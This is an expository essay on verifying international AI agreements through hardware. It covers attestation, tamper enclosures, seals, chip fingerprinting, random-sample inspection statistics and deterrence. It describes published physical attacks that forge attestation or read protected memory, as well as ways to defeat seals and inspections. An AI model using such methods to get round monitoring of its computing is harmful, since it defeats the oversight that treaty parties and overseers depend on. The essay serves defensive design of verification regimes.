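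This would expose most visible parts that somebody added or replaced after the first photographs, including silent ones that software can't detect. It wouldn't expose a trojan inside a chip or a replacement that looked identical from outside. To find those, the parties would need to take apart some servers chosen at random from the same batch. The manufacturer would also have to admit a rival's inspectors to its factory. If it refused, the inspectors could make their first record on delivery, but they wouldn't know what had happened to the server before then.

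Apple's practice of issuing the certificate last would also work if the prover and the verifier shared the authority to issue it. Each could hold a signing key, and the evaluation system would reject any server without both signatures. Either side could then keep a suspicious server out. Each side should also have its own copy of the hardware ledger, so that neither could secretly delete the record of a server or a repair.

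The chip that stores a server's identity key is a good place to start building mutual trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites open-source processors such as OpenTitan as a partial precedent for hardware that both sides can trust, but notes that they are far slower than AI chips. The identity chip doesn't need to be fast because it only has to store a key and sign a parts list, so the two sides could develop one jointly even if they never agreed on a processor for the rest of the server.

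## Altered servers, seals and protective enclosures

A chip that stores a server's identity key can also sign a statement about the software the server is running, which is called attestation. This is attractive for verifying an AI agreement because an inspector could check the statement from another country. But attestation works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four ways to defeat these protections on ordinary servers, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. The parties would therefore need to protect the servers physically as well.

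### How attestation works

Attestation usually takes five steps:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a protected program starts, the processor computes a hash of it, known as a measurement.
3. The verifier sends a random number, so that the prover can't reply with an old statement.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the random number together.
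5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved.

The processor also encrypts the program's data in memory to hide it from the server's owner. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A customer can rent a server from a cloud provider and trust only the chipmaker. A verifier could likewise trust only the chipmaker when using the prover's server.

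*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that want to use attestation to show how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processors sign a record of the software and data, which an auditor compares with detailed logs. Petrie and Aarne think this kind of system would be fairly quick to introduce and might be secure enough for regulation within one country. They doubt it would withstand a sophisticated attacker with unrestricted physical access. It also can't stop a developer from running other software that produces no record.

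The signed statement is true only if the key is still secret, the processor works as designed, and nobody else is reading or changing the protected data. The signature will still look valid if one of these conditions fails.

A statement can also be true but come from the wrong machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that, in a common way of combining attestation with an encrypted connection, an attacker could let a user check a genuine server and then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the statement to the connection, and none prevented the attack. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the weakness affected real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. A verifier checking from abroad could similarly receive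 true statements from one server while the forbidden work ran on another.

### Four attacks on a server's memory

In each of the four attacks, an attacker with physical access places a small device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. The affected products are all forms of confidential computing. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one server.

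| Attack | Made public | Products affected | Equipment cost | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Data stay secret and unaltered |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Data and attestation keys stay secret |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia Confidential Computing | Under $1,000 | Data stay secret, on newer servers too |
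| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | Data stay unaltered and, on TDX, attestation is true |

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for intercepting memory traffic at around $170,000. The new figures leave out the cost of the researchers' time, which a state could easily afford. The first two attacks worked only on an older type of memory, but TEE.fail and DDRop work on the type in current servers.

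DDRop would be the most useful of these attacks to a cheating prover. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that a virtual machine running any software the attacker chose could pass attestation as a trusted one. Most discussion of these attacks concerns a cloud company that spies on its customers, whereas a prover would want to misrepresent its own work. Intel's stronger memory protection mode stops an attacker from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but not from forging the attestation of its own virtual machine.

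DDRop also requires control of the server's software, but a prover would already have that on any server it operates. De Meulemeester and colleagues say someone can install the device in minutes and then carry out the whole attack through software. They suggest that an insider at the data centre could install the device, somebody could plant it during shipping or setup, or a government could demand access.

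The device is a visible circuit board, so inspectors who photographed the inside of the server could find it while it was in place, but they might find nothing after it was removed. KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says the attack leaves no trace. Intel (2025) acknowledges that attackers can target attestation keys with Battering RAM and a similar method, WireTap, and a stolen key still works after the thief has removed the equipment.

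The attacks also weaken Apple's plan to base attestation on hardware from at least two independent vendors because, according to Schneier, TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

### The chipmakers' replies

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside their threat models, the lists of attacks their products should withstand. Intel replied to Battering RAM and WireTap that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against a physical attacker and doesn't stop one from altering data. It said it had explained this in 2021 and didn't plan to list the problem in the usual public vulnerability database. Intel repeated this position in response to *TEE.fail* (2025), four weeks after Battering RAM became public.

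AMD's response was just as brief. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a similar report by some of the researchers behind Battering RAM. The DDRop team told both companies about its attack before publishing.

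Schneier objects that this technology is supposed to protect against physical access. He has a point, because a cloud company that can't be trusted with its customers' data has physical access to every server. The chipmakers are right that they never promised to stop such an attacker, but their marketing may have given customers a different impression.

Given the chipmakers' position, a verifier can't use attestation on current servers as its main evidence against a state that owns the building. An update probably won't change this. According to KU Leuven, Intel and AMD responded to an earlier attack from the same group with software fixes, but the new weakness is in the hardware architecture and has no easy fix.

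Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to check how well the platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners use certificates to show which machines they control. These certificates help a customer who trusts a particular cloud company to guard its servers. Under an AI agreement, they would only confirm that the server belongs to the party with a reason to tamper with it, so the parties would have to arrange physical protection themselves.

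### An enclosure that detects intrusion

Petrie and Aarne's report for ARIA, a British government research agency, is part of one proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). A small, open-source "guarantee processor" would monitor each AI chip and check that its work followed agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both chips from tampering, and could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server, a rack or a whole data centre.

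The simplest enclosure is only tamper-evident, which Petrie and Aarne consider sufficient for verifying what the chips have done. If a treaty also used the guarantee processor to block forbidden work in future, the enclosure would have to respond to tampering as well, because a state that no longer cared about being caught could break it open and remove the processor.

An enclosure can detect tampering with a fine conducting mesh in its walls. A circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if somebody cuts or drills through it. Another method sends radio waves through the inside of the box and looks for changes in how they return, but the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only against metal probes. Other sensors could detect radiation, laser light, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes. Petrie and Aarne recommend several sensors that can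 each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the system at a single point.

If the aim is to protect secrets, an enclosure that detects tampering should erase its data and keys. Until then, it should send a regular "all OK" signal, so that inspectors know to investigate when the signal stops. If the aim is to prevent forbidden use, the enclosure has to destroy the chip before the attacker can disable the guarantee processor. Engineers could do this by adding a stored electrical charge to existing hardware, or by building permanent switches into the chip, which would require changing its design. A third option, a small quantity of heat-producing material on the chip, is more experimental.

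The prover would worry about enclosures that can destroy their contents. If a rival supplied them, a hidden command might disable the prover's entire stock of AI chips during a crisis. Destruction could also ruin the evidence inspectors would need to learn what an intruder had changed.

The enclosure's sensors need a battery, or an attacker could unplug the enclosure and open it undetected. The battery also has to last through shipping and storage. Alternatively, the device can derive its secret key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, using a physically unclonable function. Damage to the wall would change the measurements and make the key unrecoverable. This works without a battery, but generating the key can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The key is also briefly exposed inside the device whenever the device uses it.

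An enclosure around an AI chip has to let heat out. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A barrier between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger box can enclose the cooler too, but then air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the box could pass its heat to a second loop outside. A network tap produces much less heat, so it would be easier to enclose.

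*Repair.* Large enclosures are quicker to design, but they're more likely to contain something that breaks. If 5% of AI chips failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would have only about a 2.5% chance of getting through the year without a failure, and would lose three or four chips on average. Ideally nobody would open the enclosure, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips. Spares suit racks where every chip connects through central switches. They are harder to use in a grid such as the one Google uses for its own AI chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

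Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare but give no rate. Even one false alarm per enclosure per century would mean 1,000 a year among 100,000 enclosures. If each destroyed a $30,000 chip, the annual loss would be $30 million. A tamper-evident enclosure would at least leave the chip working and let inspectors decide whether a fault or an intruder had caused the alarm.

### When the enclosure goes on

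An enclosure protects a device only after it is closed. If an attacker has already altered the circuit board, the enclosure makes the change harder for inspectors to find. Petrie and Aarne note that a chip-sized enclosure can be fitted early in the supply chain, and that bypassing it to alter the chip's circuits would probably require advanced laboratory tools. Ideally, they would add a larger enclosure around it to keep those tools away from the chip.

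Building the protection into new AI chips would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that it would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI. Adding enclosures and guarantee processors to existing chips would be faster and require less help from the chipmakers. But these parts would need extra protection before assembly, and might be easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip afterwards.

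They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the next big data centres. In April 2025 they still listed a tamper-evident enclosure as the first of four development projects. Chipmakers have started adding some protection of their own. AMD is building protection for the back of the silicon into its products, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). This could hinder attackers, but a shield there might also block the infrared photographs that inspectors could use to check that nobody had swapped the chip.

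Tamper-responsive enclosures exist for small devices that store secret keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four products, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the main US certification scheme. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The manufacturers publish little about how the protection works, partly because secrecy makes the devices harder to attack. A prover would have good reason to reject a secret mechanism in its own data centre, so the parties would need a design that still worked after both sides had studied it.

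Petrie and Aarne conclude that states could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though they can't estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack that takes a specialist team a week per device would be hard to hide if the prover had to repeat it on 50,000 AI chips, but might be well worth the time for a single network tap.

### Seals and the people who check them

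A seal is much simpler than an enclosure. It should show that somebody has opened the case, but it doesn't keep anyone out. To defeat one, an attacker has to open the case and then restore or replace the seal so well that an inspector doesn't notice.

Seals are often easy to defeat. Teams led by Roger Johnston, first at Los Alamos and later at Argonne, another US national laboratory, defeated more than 200 kinds, including some used for nuclear safeguards. One practised person with cheap, ordinary tools usually needed only minutes, and expensive electronic seals did little better than simple ones. The tests show that a verifier shouldn't trust a seal until a skilled opposing team has tried to defeat it. They covered a wide range of commercial products, so they don't give a failure rate for a seal that two states design for a single purpose.

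Much of Johnston's advice concerned the people who use seals. An inspector who only checks that a seal is unbroken will miss a good repair or a copy. Inspectors should know the likely attacks on the type of seal they are checking, practise on defeated examples, and compare the seal with an unused one. They should guard new seals before use and destroy old ones, because both can help an attacker make copies.

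He also proposed a seal that stores a secret and erases it as soon as somebody opens the seal. Most seals instead have to store a sign of tampering until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to remove it. With his design, an intruder would have to restore a secret they never knew to hide the tampering. Petrie and Aarne's enclosure with a key in its walls works on a similar principle.

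Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors already use for nuclear materials. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's AI chips without being detected. The few taps on a data centre's outer links need closer inspection, ideally with several types of seal that require different skills to defeat.

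### Recognising the original device

An intruder may leave the seals alone and replace the whole device with a lookalike that holds a stolen key. Inspectors could recognise the original by small differences that arise during manufacture. Two chips from the same production line never behave exactly alike, and nobody knows how to copy those differences.

Some proposals for tracking AI chips send each chip a signal and use its reply time to calculate the farthest away it could be. The chip proves its identity with a stored key, which somebody with access to the chip might extract. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, by a physical fingerprint instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

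A fingerprinting method that makes no mistakes in 50 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as about 6%. The prover could also search thousands of chips for the one most like the original, which would be harder to tell apart from it than a random chip. The fingerprint must also remain recognisable for years as the chip ages and its temperature changes. Researchers should therefore measure large numbers of chips repeatedly, then let an opposing team choose the substitutes.

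Recognising a chip by its fingerprint doesn't rule out tampering. Somebody could attach a device like the one used in DDRop without altering the GPU. The prover might also keep the genuine chip in another room and pass the verifier's questions to it, as in the diversion attacks on attestation. Tight limits on the reply time would make this harder, but it is safest for inspectors to take the fingerprint in person.

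Inspectors could fingerprint much simpler parts too, including the optical splitters in Cankaya's design. The parties could coat a splitter's case with clear resin full of tiny reflective flecks and photograph it from several angles. Copying the flecks' random pattern would be extremely difficult.

### Guards and cameras

Enclosures have advantages over human guards. They work inside a shipping crate and at night, nobody can bribe them, and they take up no space in a crowded data centre. They also keep working if the prover expels the inspectors, which is when a tamper response would matter most. A verifier monitoring hundreds of sites would struggle to find enough guards.

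The main argument against relying only on enclosures is that an attacker can practice on replicas, so inspectors might never discover the first successful attack. A camera can catch an intruder who uses an unforeseen method, because the intruder still has to walk up to the rack and open it. DDRop requires only one short visit, so continuous recording is more useful against it than an inspection every few months.

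Cameras are also available now, and Petrie and Aarne point out that data centres usually have them already. But those cameras belong to the prover, which could delete the recordings or replace them with convincing AI-generated video. The verifier would need its own cameras, which are also verification hardware and must get through the same supply chain as the taps. The prover would want to control what these cameras recorded, since they might show screens, labels or the layout of a secret system.

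The parties could handle the recordings the same way as network traffic. The prover would keep the video, the verifier's camera would send out hashes of it, and the verifier could later watch certain hours in a guarded room. This wouldn't stop somebody from holding a false picture in front of the lens, so the cameras' views should overlap.

At the American embassy in Moscow, "mishaps" disabled the cameras on the building site, and a Marine guard helped the KGB. An agreement should therefore state in advance what happens when a camera fails. A sensible rule would require inspectors to examine or replace every device the camera was watching, even if the prover has a good excuse. Guards should work in mixed teams from both countries and be unable to open the enclosures on their own.

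Enclosures and guards are most effective together. An enclosure that takes an expert six hours to open gives little protection if nobody enters the room for a month, but if a mixed team of guards passes every half hour, the expert would have to hide from them and the cameras repeatedly. The enclosure only needs to take much longer to open than anyone can stay in the room unobserved.

A verifier could afford to constantly guard the room that holds the evaluation computers, and each boundary tap could have a responsive enclosure and at least two cameras. It could not watch 100,000 AI chips that closely, so for those it would have to rely mostly on seals or tamper-evident enclosures. A determined state could sometimes defeat these, so the verifier would also have to inspect enough chips to make large-scale tampering risky.

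## Inspecting a random sample of devices: the proposals and their arithmetic

Inspectors can take apart a random sample of devices to find altered ones that got past seals and enclosures. How many they need to inspect depends mostly on how many devices the attacker has to alter. A few hundred inspections will very probably expose an attacker who altered 1% of the stock, however large the stock is. But an attacker who needs only one altered device will usually escape unless inspectors examine nearly every device.

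### Taking chips apart in parallel

Baker and colleagues propose sampling for the hardest case, in which the verifier trusts neither the company that designed a chip nor the one that made it. Inspectors would choose chips at random and scan them layer by layer, destroying them in the process. They would check that the scans match the layout the designer disclosed, and that the layout matches the circuit the designer claims to have drawn, with nothing added. Companies already do this kind of work to find out why chips fail and to fight lawsuits over copied designs.

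For the second comparison, inspectors could instead re-run the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. But the software can give different results on different runs, and running it for a single modern design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues still list matching a scanned layout to its design as an open research problem.

One microscope working through 100 layers would be slow, so they suggest three ways to divide the work:

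- Strip several copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scan all the layers at the same time.
- Scan the same layer of several chips at once, which also helps to separate real differences from noise.
- Divide each layer between many electron beams, or slice the chip vertically.

All three cost more, because they need extra or better equipment and destroy more chips.

Dividing the layers between copies also makes it harder to find a change made to only a few chips. Suppose somebody has altered one layer in 1% of the chips, and inspectors take 100 chips and scan a different layer of each. Only one chip gets scanned at the altered layer, so the chance of finding the change is 1%. If the inspectors scanned every layer of all 100 chips, it would be about 63%. The shortcut still works well when every chip has the same fault, for example because somebody altered a mask at the foundry.

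Sampling is feasible for the simple chips in a network tap. Puschner and colleagues needed 34 hours to photograph the lowest layer of their 90-nanometre chip. At that rate, 300 chips would take one microscope 14 months, or ten microscopes six weeks. A large AI chip would take one microscope more than three years, and 300 would take it over 900 years. Inspectors would have to scan only a small part of each AI chip or use much faster machines. Baker and colleagues point out that machines with 260,000 electron beams already exist, but these draw the masks for chips and don't photograph finished ones.

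### How many checks are enough?

Cankaya gives the basic formula for random sampling. If a fraction *p* of the devices is flawed and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one flawed device is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The part in brackets is the chance that one randomly chosen device is sound. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all the chosen devices are sound, in which case the inspectors find nothing. Cankaya works out these figures:

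| Devices checked | Flawed share ruled out by a clean result (95% confidence) | Chance of detecting a 1% flaw rate | Chance of detecting a 0.1% flaw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.10% | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

The formula doesn't include the size of the stock, so Cankaya concludes that the cost of checking doesn't grow with the amount of computing a verifier monitors. That is right if the attacker has to alter a fixed share of the devices, but some attackers need to alter only a fixed number. Ten altered taps are 1% of a stock of 1,000 but 0.01% of a stock of 100,000, where 300 checks would have about a 3% chance of finding any of them.

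The formula can give a tighter bound when auditors sample computations instead of devices. Cankaya imagines 200,000 AI chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. The prover sets aside another 100 chips to produce zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its data. With existing software and a fairly small model, each proof takes about 13 minutes on one chip, so the 100 chips could cover about 11,000 requests a day, which is more than the number of taps any laboratory could take apart in that time. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

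### When a check can miss the flaw

Cankaya's figures assume that "every check finds a flaw if there is one". Microscope inspections of altered chips have not always met that standard. If each check of a flawed device succeeds with probability *d*, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If inspecting a flawed device reveals the flaw only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one flaw when 1% of devices are flawed, compared with 95% under perfect detection. Inspectors would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%, since halving the detection rate roughly doubles the number of checks required.

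This is only true if the misses happen by chance. A speck of dust may hide an altered cell on one chip and leave it visible on the next, so a larger sample helps. But if the attacker has swapped two cells that look the same under the microscope, inspectors using it will miss the swap on every chip. Suppose there is an even chance that their method can reveal the attacker's change. Then checking 300 chips catches the change 48% of the time, and checking even 10,000 can't do better than 50%. In this situation, inspectors should pay for a second method that works differently, such as electrical measurements, before they enlarge the sample.

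### An example with 1,000 taps

The formula also treats the stock as unlimited, which makes little difference when the sample is a small part of it. For a smaller stock, the exact calculation is easy. Suppose inspectors choose 100 of 1,000 taps, and ten of the 1,000 are altered. The first altered tap has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being left out, the second then has an 899 in 999 chance, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives a 35% chance that the sample misses them all.

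| Altered taps | Chance of detection with perfect checks | Chance of detection if each check finds half the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Over 99% | 93% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

Even if their checks never missed an altered tap, inspectors would have to check about 260 taps to have a 95% chance of catching an attacker who had altered ten. If the attacker had altered only one, inspectors would have to check 950, so they might as well check them all.

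Inspectors can also repeat the inspection, drawing a fresh 100 taps from the whole stock each time. The chance of finding a single altered tap then rises from 10% after one round to 65% after ten, and passes 95% after 29. With ten altered taps and checks that find half the flaws, the chance of finding at least one is 40% after one round, 79% after three and 95% after six. As before, this assumes that checks miss flaws by chance. It also assumes that the attacker leaves the altered taps in place between visits.

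If the checks leave the taps intact, inspectors could instead cover the whole stock in ten rounds by never choosing the same tap twice. They would then be certain to check any tap altered before the first round. However, the prover would know which taps had already been checked and could safely alter those. A sensible compromise is to draw most of each sample from unchecked taps and the rest from those already checked.

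Repeated rounds of inspection can still be too slow. If each round has a 10% chance of finding a single altered tap, inspectors would need ten rounds on average to find it, or ten months if they come monthly. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of AI computing that occupy thousands of chips for several months, so a violation could be over before anyone found the tap.

### Choosing the devices and getting them to the laboratory

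None of these formulas works if the prover can influence which devices inspectors choose. Baker and colleagues describe how this could happen with stored data. If a prover saves space by keeping only the records whose hashes fall within a certain range, the selection looks random, but the prover could control it by making tiny changes to a record until its hash falls inside or outside that range. They think it more practical for the prover to hand over all the hashes first and for the verifier to choose from them without seeing the data. This can still fail if the prover learns the choice while the work is under way and can adjust the rest accordingly.

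The equivalent for taps is to agree on a complete list of serial numbers before the draw. The two sides could jointly generate the random numbers for the draw, as in the Secure Gateway Device. They may also want separate samples, because they fear different kinds of tampering.

If the prover can replace half the altered taps that inspectors pick with clean ones on the way to the laboratory, the effect is the same as halving the detection rate. In the example with ten altered taps, the chance of catching the attacker falls from 65% to 40%. Representatives of both sides should therefore photograph the tap in its rack, remove it together and stay with it until the inspection is finished. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors have worked under constant escort for decades, which also reassures the host that they aren't spying.

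Advance notice is just as damaging. If a technician needs two hours to replace each altered tap with a genuine one, a day's warning is enough to restore all ten. Inspectors also can't find a tap altered the morning after they leave until at least the next round, so the cameras and seals are still needed to guard against tampering between visits.

Destructive inspection gives attackers another opening because the verifier has to replace the taps it destroys. At 100 taps a month, it would need 1,200 new ones a year, more than the original stock. Unless the verifier has stockpiled enough spares, every order gives an attacker another chance to compromise the supply chain. The random draw should also include the spares, because an attacker would otherwise alter those first.

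### False alarms

A check can also wrongly flag a sound device. Suppose this happens to one sound device in 100. If inspectors check 300 taps from an honest prover, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95.1%. Perfect checks would have the same chance of exposing a prover that had altered 1% of its taps, so an alarm on its own would be almost no evidence of tampering.

The remedy for false alarms is a second examination. Inspectors should plan for it before they start, because a laboratory can't restore the layers it strips from a chip. They could keep all the original images, have experts from both countries in the room, and set aside other taps from the same batch for an independent laboratory. In the experiments on altered chips, software raised hundreds of false alarms, but people could dismiss them by looking at the images. A treaty needs a low rate of false alarms after the second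 examination.

### The pagers of 2024

In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed group backed by Iran, exploded. Israeli intelligence had secretly sold them to the group. A day later, walkie-talkies from another Israeli operation exploded too. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to *How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Times of Israel.

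Israeli agents had created this pager model for the operation and sold it under the brand of a real Taiwanese company, so no ordinary units existed. When a delivery arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put pagers through airport security scanners, which reportedly found nothing suspicious. Dawn reports that members had also carried pagers through airports to see whether they would set off alarms.

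When every device is altered, *p* is 1 and the formula simplifies to P = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If the test can't detect the alteration, *d* and P are both zero, whether the inspectors test three pagers or all 5,000. A larger sample would therefore not have helped Hezbollah, which needed a better test. If the test detects the alteration half the time, testing three pagers gives an 87.5% chance of discovery.

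Hezbollah came close to having a sample of its pagers inspected. In Ynet's *Iran was set to scan Hezbollah pagers*, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, says Israel brought forward its operation to detonate them by several weeks after learning that Hezbollah had sent three pagers to Iran for scanning. According to The Times of Israel's *NYT account reveals why Israel feared Hezbollah pager operation was compromised*, the explosions came six days after Israel learned that devices had gone to Iran.

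Yoav Gallant, Israel's defence minister at the time, says in Ynet's *New details reveal how Israel protected Hezbollah pager operation after suspicions emerged* (2026) that Israel had earlier tried to prevent an inspection. He says it killed a Hezbollah member who had become suspicious of the pagers, then destroyed testing equipment that had arrived in Lebanon, and hit other targets at the same time to hide the reason. In the New York Times version, a technician suspected the walkie-talkies instead. These accounts come largely from Israeli officials, some of whom have an interest in how people remember the operation, but the accounts agree that Israel was watching for inspections and acted before a result came in.

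A prover that knew which taps were on their way to the laboratory could likewise remove the other altered ones in the meantime. The parties should agree that nobody may touch any tap between the draw and the result, and should use a laboratory close enough to return the result quickly.

Hezbollah also had a clue that required no sampling. According to the Reuters investigation, it noticed that the batteries ran down faster than expected but kept handing out the pagers until hours before the attack. A verifier can easily record the power use and temperature of every tap and investigate any that differ from the specification. It must compare them with figures it has established itself, because if all the taps are altered, their readings will match. Looking up the product wouldn't have helped Hezbollah, since the agents had put fake shops and forum posts about the battery online.

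### Weighing the risk of being caught

A state that cheats on an AI agreement has to keep its secret for much longer than the people behind the pagers, who needed secrecy only until the day of the attack. Inspectors therefore have a chance to deter cheating even if they can't be sure of catching it.

Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, introduced the covert adversary as a middle case between the two kinds of dishonest party that cryptographers had usually assumed. The first kind follows the rules and only studies what it sees, while the second will do anything. Protecting against only the first kind gives too little security, but protecting against the second is often too inefficient. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary described many businesses, politicians and diplomats.

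Their definition includes a deterrence factor between 0 and 1. At 0.9, the honest parties will detect at least nine in ten attempts that would otherwise succeed. Some cheating still succeeds and may expose the victim's secrets. One of their methods closely resembles the random selection that nuclear scientists proposed for radiation detectors. One party prepares several disguised copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, and uses the unopened copy. With ten copies, a single bad copy goes undetected one time in ten.

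Cankaya turns this into a rule for AI agreements. Cheating is deterred when

P × C > G

where P is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain. The smallest penalty that deters is therefore G divided by P. The table gives this penalty for the stock of 1,000 taps with 100 inspected once, as a multiple of the gain.

| Altered taps and quality of checks | Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if half of all exposures go unpunished |
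|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, perfect checks | 65% | 1.5 times the gain | 3 times |
| Ten, checks find half | 40% | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| One, perfect checks | 10% | 10 times | 20 times |
| One, checks find half | 5% | 20 times | 40 times |

The third column assumes that a cheater keeps what it has gained even after discovery. If every detection comes early enough to prevent the gain, each figure in that column falls by one. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who are less deterred if they can keep the money when caught. Quick inspections therefore reduce what a cheater keeps, as well as raising the chance of detection.

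Nobody can measure the penalty or the gain well, though a penalty of 1.5 times the gain may be achievable. A state that expected a secret AI project to give it a decisive lead over its rivals might value that lead more than anything sanctions could take away. A penalty of ten or twenty times the gain would then be impossible. The parties would do better to change the design so that altering one tap isn't enough to cheat, for instance by putting two taps from different makers on each link.

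### When the accused blames a malfunction

The last column of the table shows how much larger the penalty must be when the accused can credibly deny a violation. If denial succeeds in half the cases, the penalty has to double to have the same effect.

*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains that Aumann and Lindell's original covert model lets the victim detect cheating but not prove it to anyone else. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi added a proof of cheating that any third party can check. The schemes in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) need such a proof because they can't rely on evidence that convinces only the victim. To prevent false accusations, *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) requires that a party not be labelled a cheat merely because it stops taking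 part.

Hardware has no exact equivalent of such a proof. A photograph of a foreign component proves that somebody altered the tap, but the prover can say that the verifier put the component there to spy or to discredit the prover. If both sides signed photographs of a clean circuit board when the tap went into the rack, and the component is there a year later, the tampering happened in the prover's building. The photographs don't show whether a technician acted on orders, but the agreement could make the prover responsible for everything that happens to a tap on its premises.

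Some findings will remain ambiguous. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as deliberate would soon destroy an agreement, and recalls the confident but mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. He wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms before they depend on it, and every dispute to end in a finding of either error or malice. Baker and colleagues set out some possible steps, from mild to severe:

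1. The verifier asks for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
2. Inspectors concentrate on the suspicious site, and may sample more of its devices and interview more of its staff.
3. The prover allows more intrusive checks than the agreement normally permits.
4. In an extreme case, the verifier demands that the prover switch off some or all of its AI computers during the investigation.

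The second step would be particularly useful for taps. If one of 100 inspected taps has an unexplained fault, inspectors could check the remaining 900 for the same fault. This step also gives an honest prover a reason to look after its equipment, since a careless one would face more inspections. A prover might still commit a series of small violations, each with a plausible excuse. To discourage this, Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply only with some probability. These would sometimes fall on an honest state, so the parties would have to keep them small or accept some injustice.

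### Rehearsing on replicas

The deterrence rule also assumes that the attacker faces the detection rate that inspectors measured. If the attacker has rehearsed on replicas, as Cankaya fears, the real rate may be much lower. The pager operation involved this kind of preparation, with hundreds of tests beforehand, according to Ynet's *Ex-Mossad chief reveals how Israel protected agents in Iran* (2026).

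Suppose inspectors can detect 18 of the 20 alterations that an attacker has devised. An attacker that picks one at random has a 90% chance of being detected. If it tries all 20 on replicas first, it will find the two that work, and the inspectors' real detection rate falls to zero. Rehearsal is much less useful when inspectors miss alterations by chance, because escaping detection in a rehearsal doesn't make the next attempt any safer. Rehearsal also doesn't reveal which taps the inspectors will choose.

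Cankaya still thinks the attacker has a hard task, since it must get past every layer of defence at once, each time it attacks. That is a good reason to use several methods of inspection, but the attacker must not be able to practise against any of them. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of a verification system so that experts can test them, while keeping others confidential. For sampled taps, the design would be public, and the verifier could keep secret some of the tests it runs in its own laboratory. The prover might object that a secret test could be used to steal data, so these tests are best suited to taps that have never carried its traffic.

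Rehearsing an attack also requires skilled people. Two academics interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers and Europe has at least 200. One thought only a handful of American groups do very good work on attacks. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might be able to identify most of the other side's leading specialists and give them a chance to report a violation. A state could train new people in secret, but the team practising on replicas would then be less experienced.
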